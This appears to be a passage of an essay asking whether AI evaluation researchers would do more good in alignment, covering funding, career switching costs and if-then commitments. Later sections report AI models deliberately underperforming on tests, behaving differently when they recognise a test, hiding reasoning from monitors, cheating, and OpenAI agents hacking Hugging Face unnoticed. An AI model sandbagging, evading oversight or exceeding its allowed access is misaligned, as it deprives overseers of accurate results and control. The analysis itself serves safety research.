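MATS divides the work in a similar way, with a separate track for theory. It puts evaluations in the same track as interpretability and oversight, which suggests that the three require the same basic skills, though MATS may also group them to make applications easier to process. Beyond the general application, candidates may have to complete further assessments that depend on the track, stream and mentor they apply to, according to MATS's *autumn 2026* page.

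The overlap should grow as evaluators move from testing what models can do to testing what they tend to do. In 2024, Barnes wanted METR to do more of this. She also hoped researchers would build models that deliberately underperform on tests, so evaluators could practise catching them. An alignment researcher would need hardly any retraining to start on that work.

Automation may reduce the overlap again, because AI agents are taking over the experimental work that evaluation, interpretability and alignment training share. The work left for people depends more on knowing a particular field, so an evaluator and an interpretability researcher who could easily have swapped jobs in 2023 might find it harder in 2027.

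Very few people in these fields can create a new research programme. The founders of evaluation groups may be among them, since someone had to work out how to turn a disaster scenario into repeatable tasks. If so, critics should worry more about the alignment work those few founders would have done than about the work of the engineers they hired. But a talent for inventing tests may not extend to inventing training methods.

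### Comparative advantage

Moving an evaluator into alignment might not help, even if they would be an excellent alignment researcher. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, are available to fill one job in evaluation and one in alignment. The table shows how many points each would produce per year in each job, using invented numbers.

| | Evaluation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 |

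We assume for now that a point is worth the same in both fields. With Ana in evaluation and Ben in alignment, the total is 15. If they swap, alignment gains one point but evaluation loses six, so the total falls to 10. So Ana should work on evaluations even though she is better than Ben at alignment.

Ana gives up 0.6 points of alignment for each point of evaluation, while Ben gives up 1.25. Because Ana gives up less, economists would say that Ana has a comparative advantage in evaluation.

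Now suppose that Ana would produce 14 points in alignment instead of 6, and the other numbers stay the same. The original arrangement still produces 15 points, but swapping now produces 18. Ana is still the better evaluator by the same margin, but now gives up 1.4 points of alignment for each point of evaluation, which is more than Ben gives up. Moving Ana to alignment therefore raises total output, as it would whenever Ana could produce more than 11 points there.

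If Ben is an average alignment researcher, Ana's *q* is 1.2 in the first example and 2.8 in the second, and the swap is worthwhile only if *q* is above 2.2. In the first example, then, Ana should stay in evaluations even though she would be better than the average alignment researcher. Critics sometimes seem to assume that any such evaluator must be in the wrong job.

The assumption that points are equally valuable also matters. In the first example, swapping would be right if a point of evaluation were worth less than a sixth of a point of alignment. But someone who valued evaluation so little would presumably prefer to have both people work on alignment, if there were room for them. Together they would produce 11 points of alignment, which is better than the original arrangement if a point of evaluation is worth less than 0.6 points of alignment.

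If the two jobs needed exactly the same skills, Ana's lead over Ben would be the same in both, and it would make no difference who did which. The only decision would be how many people each field should have. The overlap in experimental skills suggests that many engineers are close to this situation. Critics who think the field has too many evaluators can then reasonably ask for fewer, but they gain little by choosing which of these engineers should move. The choice matters a great deal for the rare evaluator who would have been a first-rate theorist.

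### The cost of changing direction

These examples assume that people can change jobs without losing anything. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, to estimate how much money it takes to get established scientists to change topics.

The NIH usually lets scientists propose whatever they like, but it sometimes sets money aside for a chosen topic and invites applications. Myers used an algorithm to compare each invitation with each scientist's earlier papers, scoring two texts as similar if they shared many terms that were rare elsewhere. Across more than 20 million pairs of a scientist and an invitation, the average chance that the scientist would apply was about one in 1,800. Myers then estimated how that chance varied with the similarity of the topic and the money available, allowing for the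 likely number of competitors.

Scientists would move one standard deviation further from their past work only for about four times as much expected funding. An earlier version of the abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year and called the move "a qualitatively small difference".

The estimate concerns a small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, while testing a vaccine in monkeys against a relative of HIV would be about average in similarity. The estimate implies that the team would want roughly four times the expected funding to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue one. Most of the people who applied were already very close to the topic. *Nudging science in new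 directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

If evaluators were this inflexible, hardly any would move to interpretability for an amount a non-profit could pay. But they are probably more flexible, for two reasons. First, a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas evaluators and interpretability researchers can use the same computers and often the same models. Second, the NIH applicants whose later output Myers studied had already written an average of about 17 papers as first or last author, the positions that usually mark the main contributors. Many evaluators joined near the start of their careers, and few people in their field had that much experience in any area.

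Myers also measured willingness to move, which is different from ability. NIH staff said they often used these invitations to fill gaps in what they funded, so some of the topics may have been unpopular. People in AI safety may care less about money and more about which work reduces risk. That could make a researcher much easier to move if they decide another approach is more urgent, but an evaluator who thinks alignment theory is hopeless might hardly respond to a fourfold increase in funding.

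Redirecting scientists may be worthwhile even at a high price. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. The study is good evidence that established researchers resist changing topics, but it can't be used to calculate what an evaluator would produce in alignment.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, come closer to measuring that. They found that the impact of research falls steeply as researchers move further from their earlier work. Nature Asia reports that their main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, and that large moves were associated with fewer citations and a lower chance of a paper reaching the top 5% by citations. Papers on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because so many people needed the information, but researchers whose earlier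 work was further from the topic still did markedly worse.

A referee in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) suggested that changes in journals' preferences or the timing of rewards, rather than lost skill, might explain part of the pattern. Researchers whose work is going badly may also be more likely to change topics. The referee also thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing direction. In AI safety, citations are an especially poor guide to whether someone has made a dangerous system less likely.

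Still, even a modest penalty for changing fields can change the answer. In the second example, Ana and Ben would produce 18 points a year if they swapped and 15 if they stayed. If changing fields permanently reduced each one's output by more than a sixth, the swap would do more harm than good. If it only halved their output for the first year, they would produce nine points that year and 18 each year after, so they would take three years to catch up with what they would have produced by staying.

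Ana would have faced no such penalty if she had gone into alignment straight from university. Evaluation groups that recruited graduates may therefore have taken more away from alignment than it could regain if the same people switched now.

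## Why did researchers and funders choose evaluations?

Evaluation work produces results quickly, and from late 2023 funders and governments were keen to have it. Some researchers had also lost faith in alignment research. The reason people chose evaluations matters because those who came for the funding might have worked on alignment if the money had been there instead, while those who had already given up on alignment probably wouldn't have.

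### Wentworth's selection model

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field selects for people who work on easy problems. He imagined two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a MATS place or a short grant. Alice chooses to work on the diamond-and-camera problem, and Bob on debate between AI systems.

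After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly realises that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results. Wentworth thinks they don't help solve any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives, but Bob continues because he feels he is making progress and his funders can see output.

Researchers and funders could have moved toward evaluations without being cynical. Funders can easily see whether a researcher has produced something, but they can hardly measure how much the work helps humanity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and after six months 10% of the first group and 70% of the second have something to show. If only those people continue, five are left on the hard problem and 35 on the easy one. The hard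 problem's share has fallen from a half to an eighth, although nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more.

Wentworth added that the easy problem may be the right one to work on. His account explains why some work becomes popular, regardless of its quality.

He also thought many people turn away before they have really tried. His third character, Carol, takes up the same problem as Alice and wonders whether any solution could work without trusting the cameras. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she returns to an easier version of the problem. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by deciding that near-term AI systems will solve the hard version for her.

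Wentworth thought most of the alignment field was making Bob's mistake, and Bob's easy problem is itself alignment research. None of these examples involves evaluations, but Wentworth's account fits evaluations well. A team can build a benchmark and run several models on it during one short grant, and it will have scores to report however well the models do. Ngo has also remarked that evaluations are easy to start.

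If this is why people became evaluators, most of them would otherwise have picked another tractable project, as Bob did. They might have worked on debate, for example, or attacked models to find their weaknesses. Some of those projects count as alignment research, so *s*, the share who would otherwise have done alignment research, could be quite high. But Wentworth would consider that work nearly worthless, so a critic who uses his explanation can't easily claim that the typical evaluator would have done something much more useful.

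In Alice's case, the loss to alignment depends on when an evaluation group hires her. Alignment loses nothing if she has already given up. If the group hires her before she starts, alignment loses a few months of her work and, in the invented example, a one-in-ten chance that she would have made progress. At those odds, a group that hired all 50 people headed for the hard problem would take away five who would have made progress, which is a large loss for a field with about a dozen theorists.

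### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter compared Wentworth to the language researchers who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching and were wrong about where progress would come from. Wentworth replied that he could accept most work in a field being poor, but that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. The commenter answered that AI research had long had the same problem. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale when it came out.

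The two then found they largely agreed about interpretability. Wentworth considered most of the work poor, but thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. So even by his standards, an evaluation group that hires a good interpretability researcher may be taking someone valuable from alignment, though perhaps not someone who would have solved those problems in time.

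One commenter also objected that theorists can't agree on which problems are the hard ones. Christiano, for example, published 27 points of disagreement with a list by the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that most people's views of the problem must therefore be wrong, so a researcher who refuses to give up may spend years on something irrelevant. The commenter guessed that stubbornness had done the field about as much damage as the lure of easy problems. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* described much of what Wentworth complained about as "correct prioritization by tractability".

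This seems to me the most serious objection, because Alice and Bob would look the same whether the selection worked or failed, and it worked if Alice's problem was hopeless.

Wentworth blamed recruitment for the lack of progress on hard problems. He thought the field drew too heavily on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that the typical member lacked the technical background to make progress. He wanted people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. A reply disputed his claim about student clubs with figures from MATS, where only about 20% of participants in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. But if Wentworth is right about the technical background needed, few of the engineers at evaluation groups would have made progress on the problems he cares about.

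Several people backed up his account of incentives from experience. One said almost all junior researchers have reason to keep churning out papers for too long, and would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. Another recalled that around 2019 or 2020, before ARC Evals existed, people said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related. Evaluations can't have created these incentives, although they may have given people something new to work on in response.

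### Open Philanthropy's two calls for evaluations

Funders' choices matter a lot because one funder is so large. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview, estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million in 2025. That is over 70% of the total for the funders the overview covers, though a few grants may appear twice.

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, meaning language models with a scaffold. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. It wanted the benchmarks because some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Most existing benchmarks asked self-contained questions, and the few that tested agents mostly used games or simple errands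 on the web, so both sides could interpret the scores to fit their own views.

Open Philanthropy wanted tasks important enough that sceptics would worry if an AI system succeeded and pessimists would be reassured if it failed. One example was the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars.

The call excluded projects that measured models' alignment, values, ethics or fairness, as well as tests of whether agents would refuse harmful requests. A researcher with an idea for a propensity evaluation had to find money elsewhere or propose a capability test instead. This gave researchers who needed a grant a direct incentive to work on capability evaluations.

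Ajeya Cotra, who had helped pose the diamond-and-camera problem, led the call. Open Philanthropy named a METR task suite as an example of an eligible project, and disclosed that Cotra is married to Christiano, whose organisation had incubated METR. Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, had co-founded Open Philanthropy. Because the funder, the evaluators and the people designing the policy knew each other so well, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently. The connections don't show that anyone's judgement was wrong.

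The call closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy had opened another call, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million, and its reasons had changed. Companies and governments were now making plans that depended on test results, and Open Philanthropy worried that the tests weren't good enough for this. Many were too easy, and could at best show that a model was not dangerous. Evaluators also understood too little about how further training or better tools would change a model's score, and outside groups had trouble getting access to the models.

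It also wanted much harder tasks than in 2023, when it had looked for ones that would take an expert a few hours or more. In 2025 it thought it would probably need tasks that take world-class experts days. It pointed out that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had risen from under 2% to 25% since the benchmark's release.

### Did evaluation money replace alignment money?

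*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, found that 68% of its $28 million for technical safety went to evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for all other technical safety work fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and was projected to fall to $11 million in 2024. The analyst spent a few hours on the count, classified most grants by name alone, and acknowledged errors.

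Even if these figures are right, evaluations can't explain the whole decline. Annual funding for other technical work fell by about $51 million between 2022 and 2024, and the benchmark call gave out $25 million in total. If all of that money had otherwise gone to the other work, it would account for just under half of the fall. About $19 million of the fall came in 2023, but the call didn't open until November of that year.

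Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, gave a different explanation. He said a shortage of grantmakers had hurt the organization's technical safety funding, and that it had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. When his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they were somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start.

An open call with published criteria is presumably an efficient way for a tiny team to give away $25 million. If so, evaluations took some of the grantmakers' attention away from alignment, but without the call much of the money might have gone unspent. Critics can reasonably reply that few good agent benchmarks were ready to start in 2023 either, and Open Philanthropy got them by asking, so it might have got more alignment projects the same way.

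It is less clear that the same people would have answered. One grant of about $1 million went to a Princeton project led by Karthik Narasimhan, who builds AI agents. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a forum post, complained that at least two grants had gone to professors doing this kind of work. These professors were not alignment researchers, and without the grants they would most likely have kept building agents, so *s* is about zero for them.

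### The suspicion that funders like visible products

A less flattering theory, from a LessWrong commenter, is that funders choose evaluations because they produce a concrete result to point to, while theoretical research often produces nothing and policy work often changes no policy. AI companies also like evaluations, the commenter argued, so they will use the results and stay on good terms with the funder. The commenter called this speculation and gave no evidence about any particular grant.

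Wentworth told a similar story about the companies. In it, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI consults two safety thinkers and adopts the views of the one whose position could loosely be read as allowing the race to continue.

Some of Open Philanthropy's statements fit the theory. In its review of 2024, it mentioned that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks. But a funder that only wanted to reduce risk would have been just as pleased by this, because a test can't affect a company's decisions if the company never uses it.

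The funder's later spending, once it had more money and staff, is better evidence. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments for technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The $25 million for benchmarks equals about 15% of that broader 2024 total. The technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a fellowship on the team. One of the team's calls for proposals that year set aside roughly $40 million for 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki, an automated reference site.

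| Funding | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmark call, 2023–24 | $25 million | Capability benchmarks |
| Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | Aligning superintelligent AI |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | More than $70 million over two years | Technical safety, including AI control |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68 million over three years | Benchmarks, data and the economics of AI |

The largest of these grants went to alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" when Resolution announced it in July 2026. It is more than six times the total awarded in the benchmark call. A funder that mainly wanted safe, visible products would be unlikely to give its largest technical AI safety grant to a month-old organisation trying to align superintelligence. But Coefficient's preferences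 may have changed since 2023, so this is only modest evidence about why it funded benchmarks then.

The critics' case would be strongest if people went into evaluations because a funder happened to prefer that work, since a $25 million call for alignment proposals in November 2023 might then have sent many of the same people into alignment. One critic of Open Philanthropy's portfolio described people knowingly doing work that wouldn't matter "because that's where the jobs are", and had recently met two who had more or less burned out as a result. Two people are little evidence, but the opportunity-cost argument is about people like them.

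### Demand from governments and companies

Governments and AI companies also wanted tests. Around the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments, and a network of government institutes agreed to share information about capability evaluations. UK AISI issued its own request for tests. The institute and its American counterpart examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using benchmarks from Open Philanthropy's first call.

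A government can base a rule on a test result, but it can't do much with a half-solved problem in alignment theory. UK AISI didn't start a fund for alignment research until July 2025.

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grantmaking at Coefficient and posts as lukeprog, listed the network of government institutes, along with companies' if-then policies, among the most concrete progress on worst-case risks. He was partly judging his own employer's strategy. Government interest was already uneven by then. Open Philanthropy thought politicians were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and cited the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required risk assessments.

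If this demand would have existed anyway, someone would have had to meet it. Without METR, many of its staff might have run much the same tests at UK AISI or inside an AI company, in which case alignment would have gained almost nobody. People with no connection to alignment would have produced other tests. For example, the training organisation Arcadia Impact organised a team of experienced software engineers to design evaluations for UK AISI.

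But the AI safety community created part of the demand. People from the same small group promoted if-then commitments and then built the tests those commitments required. If they had worked on something else in 2023, there might have been fewer evaluation jobs anywhere, including in government. The critics' counterfactual makes more sense for that early decision by a few leaders than for an engineer who took a job at METR two years later.

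### People who had given up on alignment research

Some people moved because they thought alignment research was failing. The clearest example is Irving, who left DeepMind to work on coordination because alignment was progressing too slowly. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave a history of the field that was nearly the opposite of his, calling theoretical research "a castle in the clouds" and saying the community's worst mistake had been waiting too long to experiment with real models. Another commenter argued that if powerful AI is five years away or less, developers won't have time to adopt a completely new approach, so safety researchers should work with the current one.

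A third cause was partly judgement and partly fashion. One theorist wrote that when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. They may have trusted the institute's pessimism without examining the mathematics themselves.

These arguments explain the shortage of theorists better than the supply of evaluators. Someone who stops believing in theory can move to interpretability, alignment training or control, all of which involve experiments on real models. They would need a further reason to prefer evaluations, such as thinking that all technical alignment work is too slow or that persuading governments is the most urgent task. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, gave roughly the second reason, saying that alarming demonstrations were less exciting as science but probably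 had much more influence on policy.

Without evaluation jobs, people who had lost faith in technical alignment would mostly have gone into governance, as Alice did, or into advocacy. Their *s* would be low, and the work they gave up would count toward *w*, the value of other useful work forgone. People who had lost faith only in theoretical alignment work would have a higher *s*, because many of them would have become good interpretability researchers.

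Asking people why they moved won't settle which explanation is right. Wentworth expects people who turn away from hard problems to give sincere but mistaken reasons, and evaluators could say the same of a theorist who has spent ten years on one approach. How people respond to changes in funding is better evidence, and the large alignment grants of 2026 provide an early test. If evaluators stayed out of alignment because of funding, some should now be leaving for places like Resolution.

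So far there is little sign of researchers leaving evaluations for alignment. Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, so they already worked in the field. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from engineers and experimental researchers who want more rigour, which might well attract evaluators, but it is too soon to know how many will go. Meanwhile, at least three prominent safety researchers have moved in the other direction, to METR. One of them, Greenblatt, left Redwood when it was about to have more money for technical research than ever before.

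## Is measuring dangerous capabilities worth more or less than alignment research?

In 2023, models were safe only because they couldn't do much, which gave Barnes a good reason to test their capabilities rather than work on alignment. That reason has since weakened, and the political plan behind evaluations has partly failed. Evaluation groups have found other useful work, but whether a year of it is worth more than a year of alignment research depends largely on beliefs about the future that nobody can check yet.

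### Barnes's case in 2023

Barnes began by asking why anyone would build or release an AI system that could destroy humanity. She thought they would either wrongly believe it was safe, or know it was risky but expect a competitor to do something dangerous anyway. A good test would correct the false belief. If companies could also agree on what to do when a model failed the test, each would feel less pressure from competitors to go ahead.

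Alignment had little bearing on dangerous capability evaluations while models like text-davinci-003 failed only because they weren't capable enough. Barnes expected that a model would eventually be able to do something dangerous but decline to do it. Evaluators would then have to find out whether it would always decline or was waiting for an opportunity to act.

Evaluators would write detailed standards, persuade sympathetic companies to adopt them, and then offer them to governments as rules ready to become compulsory. Barnes thought a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could reasonably spend a few percent of that checking whether the resulting model might destroy the world.

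She still thought alignment research was necessary, since much of the value of evaluations would come from alignment researchers using the extra year she hoped to gain. One early sceptic doubted they would get that year, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a test found something dangerous. The sceptic wanted people to push immediately for hard limits on AI capabilities, which evaluations might help enforce.

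### Capability tests on stronger models

By early 2026 evaluators were struggling to show what the best models couldn't do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's time-horizon suite. Opus 4.6 was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours. Most of the tasks behind the original measurement had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so METR needed much longer ones.

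Longer tasks would help for a while, but they wouldn't stop a model from deliberately doing badly on a test, a problem Barnes described in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Earlier models did little reasoning before they answered, so they could hardly have planned this. OpenAI's newer models could do 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning first, and OpenAI hid that reasoning from users. A model could use it to recognise a METR test, guess that a high score would cause trouble, and decide to do a mediocre job.

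Barnes did not think this was very likely. She objected that a weak, harmless model and a strong, scheming one would get the same score.

In 2023 she hoped to deal with such models by training them on the test tasks, since only an extremely capable model could keep itself from improving. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

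This kind of review works only while people, or AI systems they trust, can follow a model's reasoning. Barnes looked at ten examples published by OpenAI and found strange shorthand and half-sentences that sometimes contradicted each other. She didn't think the language had drifted far enough to hide long plans, but it was moving in that direction.

Models have also become better at noticing tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test, so evaluators looking for deception need access to the models' internals. Evaluators need interpretability research to understand those internals.

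A high score is still good evidence that a model is dangerous, because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks. But low scores are less reassuring than they were in 2023, and will become reassuring again only if alignment and interpretability researchers make progress. For anyone who wants tests to show that a model is safe, this makes alignment research more valuable relative to more capability tests.

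Barnes had also come to think that the field emphasized testing models just before release too much. By then the company has spent the money, thieves may be able to steal the model, and employees want to use it. She would rather companies studied their existing models before a training run and decided how much more powerful the next one could safely be.

She even suggested that testing models before release could do harm, though she called this "a bit of a hot take". A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it delays the release, outsiders may not find out how dangerous the model is until the company has built a stronger one. METR became known for testing models before release, so if she is right, it did some of its early work at the wrong time.

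In 2026, during her exchange with Habryka about METR's staff, Barnes described a purpose for METR that depends less on commitments from companies. She said METR tries to keep assessing, in a boring and neutral way, how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are. Politicians may one day be much more willing to act, and they will then need good information. METR can also look for faults in companies' safeguards and make the companies more likely to disclose serious incidents. Habryka said he was "honestly confused" about how METR's work was supposed to help, although he generally thought it good for people to understand what was going on.

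### Ngo's four criteria

Ngo's thread about evaluations is more useful for choosing between them than for deciding whether to do them at all. He wanted a good evaluation to meet four criteria:

- **Rigour.** It should be simple enough for onlookers to see that its designers couldn't have rigged the result. Every arbitrary choice gives them another way to get the answer they wanted.
- **Signal across scales.** A pass mark is informative only around the time that models reach it. Ngo preferred measurements that can track improvements over several orders of magnitude.
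- **A clearly worrying capability.** Most people worry about hacking and deception. Tests of whether AI can do AI research mainly worry people who already believe in extinction risk.
- **A useful response.** The result should create an obvious point at which people act. If nobody knows what the action would be, working that out is often more valuable than building the test.

METR's time-horizon graph does well on the second criterion because it covers models from very weak to very strong, though its error margins are now wide for the strongest models. It does worse on the fourth. *Measuring is not enough anymore* reports that an article in *The Atlantic* used the time horizon as evidence that AI is not an economic bubble, which is not the response a safety researcher would hope for. The quick biology tests behind Anthropic's first safety policy have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.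 They concern an obviously frightening ability and were tied to a planned response, but they became much less informative once models passed them.

The criteria are also in tension. An if-then commitment needs a threshold, whereas Ngo thinks thresholds make tests short-lived. A company can set a threshold on a continuous scale, but it then has to justify where it set it.

Some evidence suggests that many evaluations lack rigour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations, in which Mayne and colleagues at UK AISI and Oxford found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring and claimed more than their evidence supported. The review covered evaluations of all kinds, so it does not show how good METR's tests are. UK AISI researchers who criticised studies of scheming still wanted that research to continue, with better methods.

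When a reader asked Ngo whether he had seen grants that were a poor use of money, he said he still favoured funding talented people to work on evaluations and wanted to influence how they did it. His thread therefore only weakly supports moving people to alignment. He also expected a few evaluations to be far better than the rest, as in most of science. If so, alignment would gain little from the average evaluator, and moving the best ones could remove most of the value of evaluation work.

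### The argument that evaluation regimes are harmful

Gabriel Alfour, the ControlAI adviser who wants money moved from evaluations to campaigning, doubts that evaluation groups should exist. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, which interviewed him, he co-founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy, who made the tobacco comparison. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (Alfour, 2026) gives three reasons for a similar view.

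Alfour first argues that evaluations matter only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous systems. In a published account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk, Apollo had assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replied that there was no such regulation. In early 2026 he knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

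A commenter objected that AI regulation does exist, citing the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea. The commenter believed that evaluators had often helped get such laws passed and implemented. This is a good reply to the claim that AI is unregulated, but Alfour was asking for laws that require independent tests and force companies to act on the results. The commenter did not show that any of these laws does both.

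Others answered that lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody has invented, and much easier to make an existing voluntary test compulsory. Lawmakers could instead create a powerful agency and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will. This argument is convincing for laws that depend on what a model can do, but less so for the limits on computing power that Habryka wanted, which regulators can enforce without a capability test.

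Alfour's second argument is that, since leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, companies should bear the burden of proving that their research won't kill everyone. He thinks evaluation groups instead assume that a company may continue until somebody else shows that a particular system is dangerous. He quotes UK AISI's statement that its tests are not meant to designate any system as "safe".

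The commenter who had listed the laws replied that, in common-law countries at least, AI stays unregulated until the public persuades legislators to act. Drug makers in the United States could once sell almost anything they liked. The commenter argued that the Food and Drug Administration got its strong powers in 1962 because a disaster had outraged the public and earlier laws had prepared the way.

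The drug example also shows that testing need not put the burden of proof on the public, since drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug. If the law treated AI companies the same way, they would need evidence that their models were safe, not just a lack of evidence that they were dangerous. Capability tests can't provide evidence of safety for a very capable model, so such a law would probably increase demand for alignment research.

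Alfour's third complaint is that evaluation groups depend on the companies they test. The companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and what they may say afterwards. Insiders told Alfour they couldn't publicly criticise the companies without losing access. He quotes Barnes saying that METR's early tests did not amount to "meaningful oversight". He also points out that staff move between the evaluation groups and the companies, and often know each other socially.

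The commenter thought staff would inevitably move back and forth when expertise is rare, as with Wall Street and its regulators, but found the worry about losing access much more convincing. Alfour also says evaluation groups avoid talking about extinction. This charge is now weaker against METR, because *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) describes Barnes as outspoken about AI risk and reports that she has become blunter.

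A sympathetic reader of Alfour's essay added that evaluators can do harm by being accurate. If they tell an official that a model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe, the official may relax, and later regret not having been pushed to take AI more seriously. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, lists a similar problem, the "normalization of inaction", among four political weaknesses of evaluations. If worrying results keep appearing and nothing follows, people may get used to ignoring them.

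Alfour wants evaluators and their funders to tell lawmakers and the public about extinction risk and campaign for a ban on superintelligence. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most people and policymakers have never heard of the risk. If he is right about everything, evaluations do more harm than good, but the people who leave them should move into political campaigning. He does not claim that they would do more good as alignment researchers.

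### The record of if-then commitments

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that "if-then commitments are dead." He thought that no company or country had really signed on to them, and that the few that did anything similar had regretted it. He had also never heard of a workable proposal for connecting a capability test to a law. He estimated that about 60% of the field's people and money had gone into such plans.

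Karnofsky has a stake in the answer because he helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and has since gone to work at Anthropic. He wrote in the post that his first goal was to give developers a reason to build protections quickly. He argued that a company that has said it can't safely train a certain model without better protections will try hard to build them, even if everyone knows it might change the policy later. METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), similarly described the policies in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* as a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with AI's abilities.

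By this standard, the commitments partly worked. Anthropic says its policy led to better safeguards, and Karnofsky thinks the general practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding protections to match has affected companies quite significantly.

Dangerous capability evaluations did much worse as a way to make companies stop. Barnes had hoped shared standards would relieve competitive pressure, but that pressure weakened them. Mowshowitz agreed that it was oversimplified but not wrong to say that Anthropic had loosened its policy because of competitive pressure. Many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless.

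Karnofsky accepted that some of the founding hopes now look untenable, though he did not consider the matter settled. But he thought the same three years had been even worse for people who wanted to slow AI down immediately, because he had seen roughly no appetite for that. Habryka replied by citing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers liable for harm, and calls in Congress to halt data-centre construction. Karnofsky cited SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which he thought contained important elements of the companies' policies.

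The governor vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 became law, which so far supports Karnofsky's view of what legislators will pass. It does not show that SB 53 will be enough. One participant who had disagreed with Habryka later told him that his view of the policies had held up better.

Karnofsky also argued that enthusiasm for evaluations came before if-then commitments, and that evaluations have several benefits that don't depend on those commitments. Habryka, however, recalled that the commitments had seemed central when he talked with people thinking of joining METR or Apollo and when he assessed the two groups for grants. But he withdrew a suggestion that most of Anthropic's safety work had been organised around its policy, lowering his estimate to 15–20%.

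The commitments failed to make companies stop, which removes part of the original case for evaluations, probably the largest part for people who joined in 2023. Evaluations are still useful for informing governments and the public about what models can do.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's best-known recent work was closer to a propensity evaluation than to a dangerous capability evaluation. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of what some of OpenAI's agents had done when they attacked Hugging Face, and why. The attack happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and OpenAI did not know about it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

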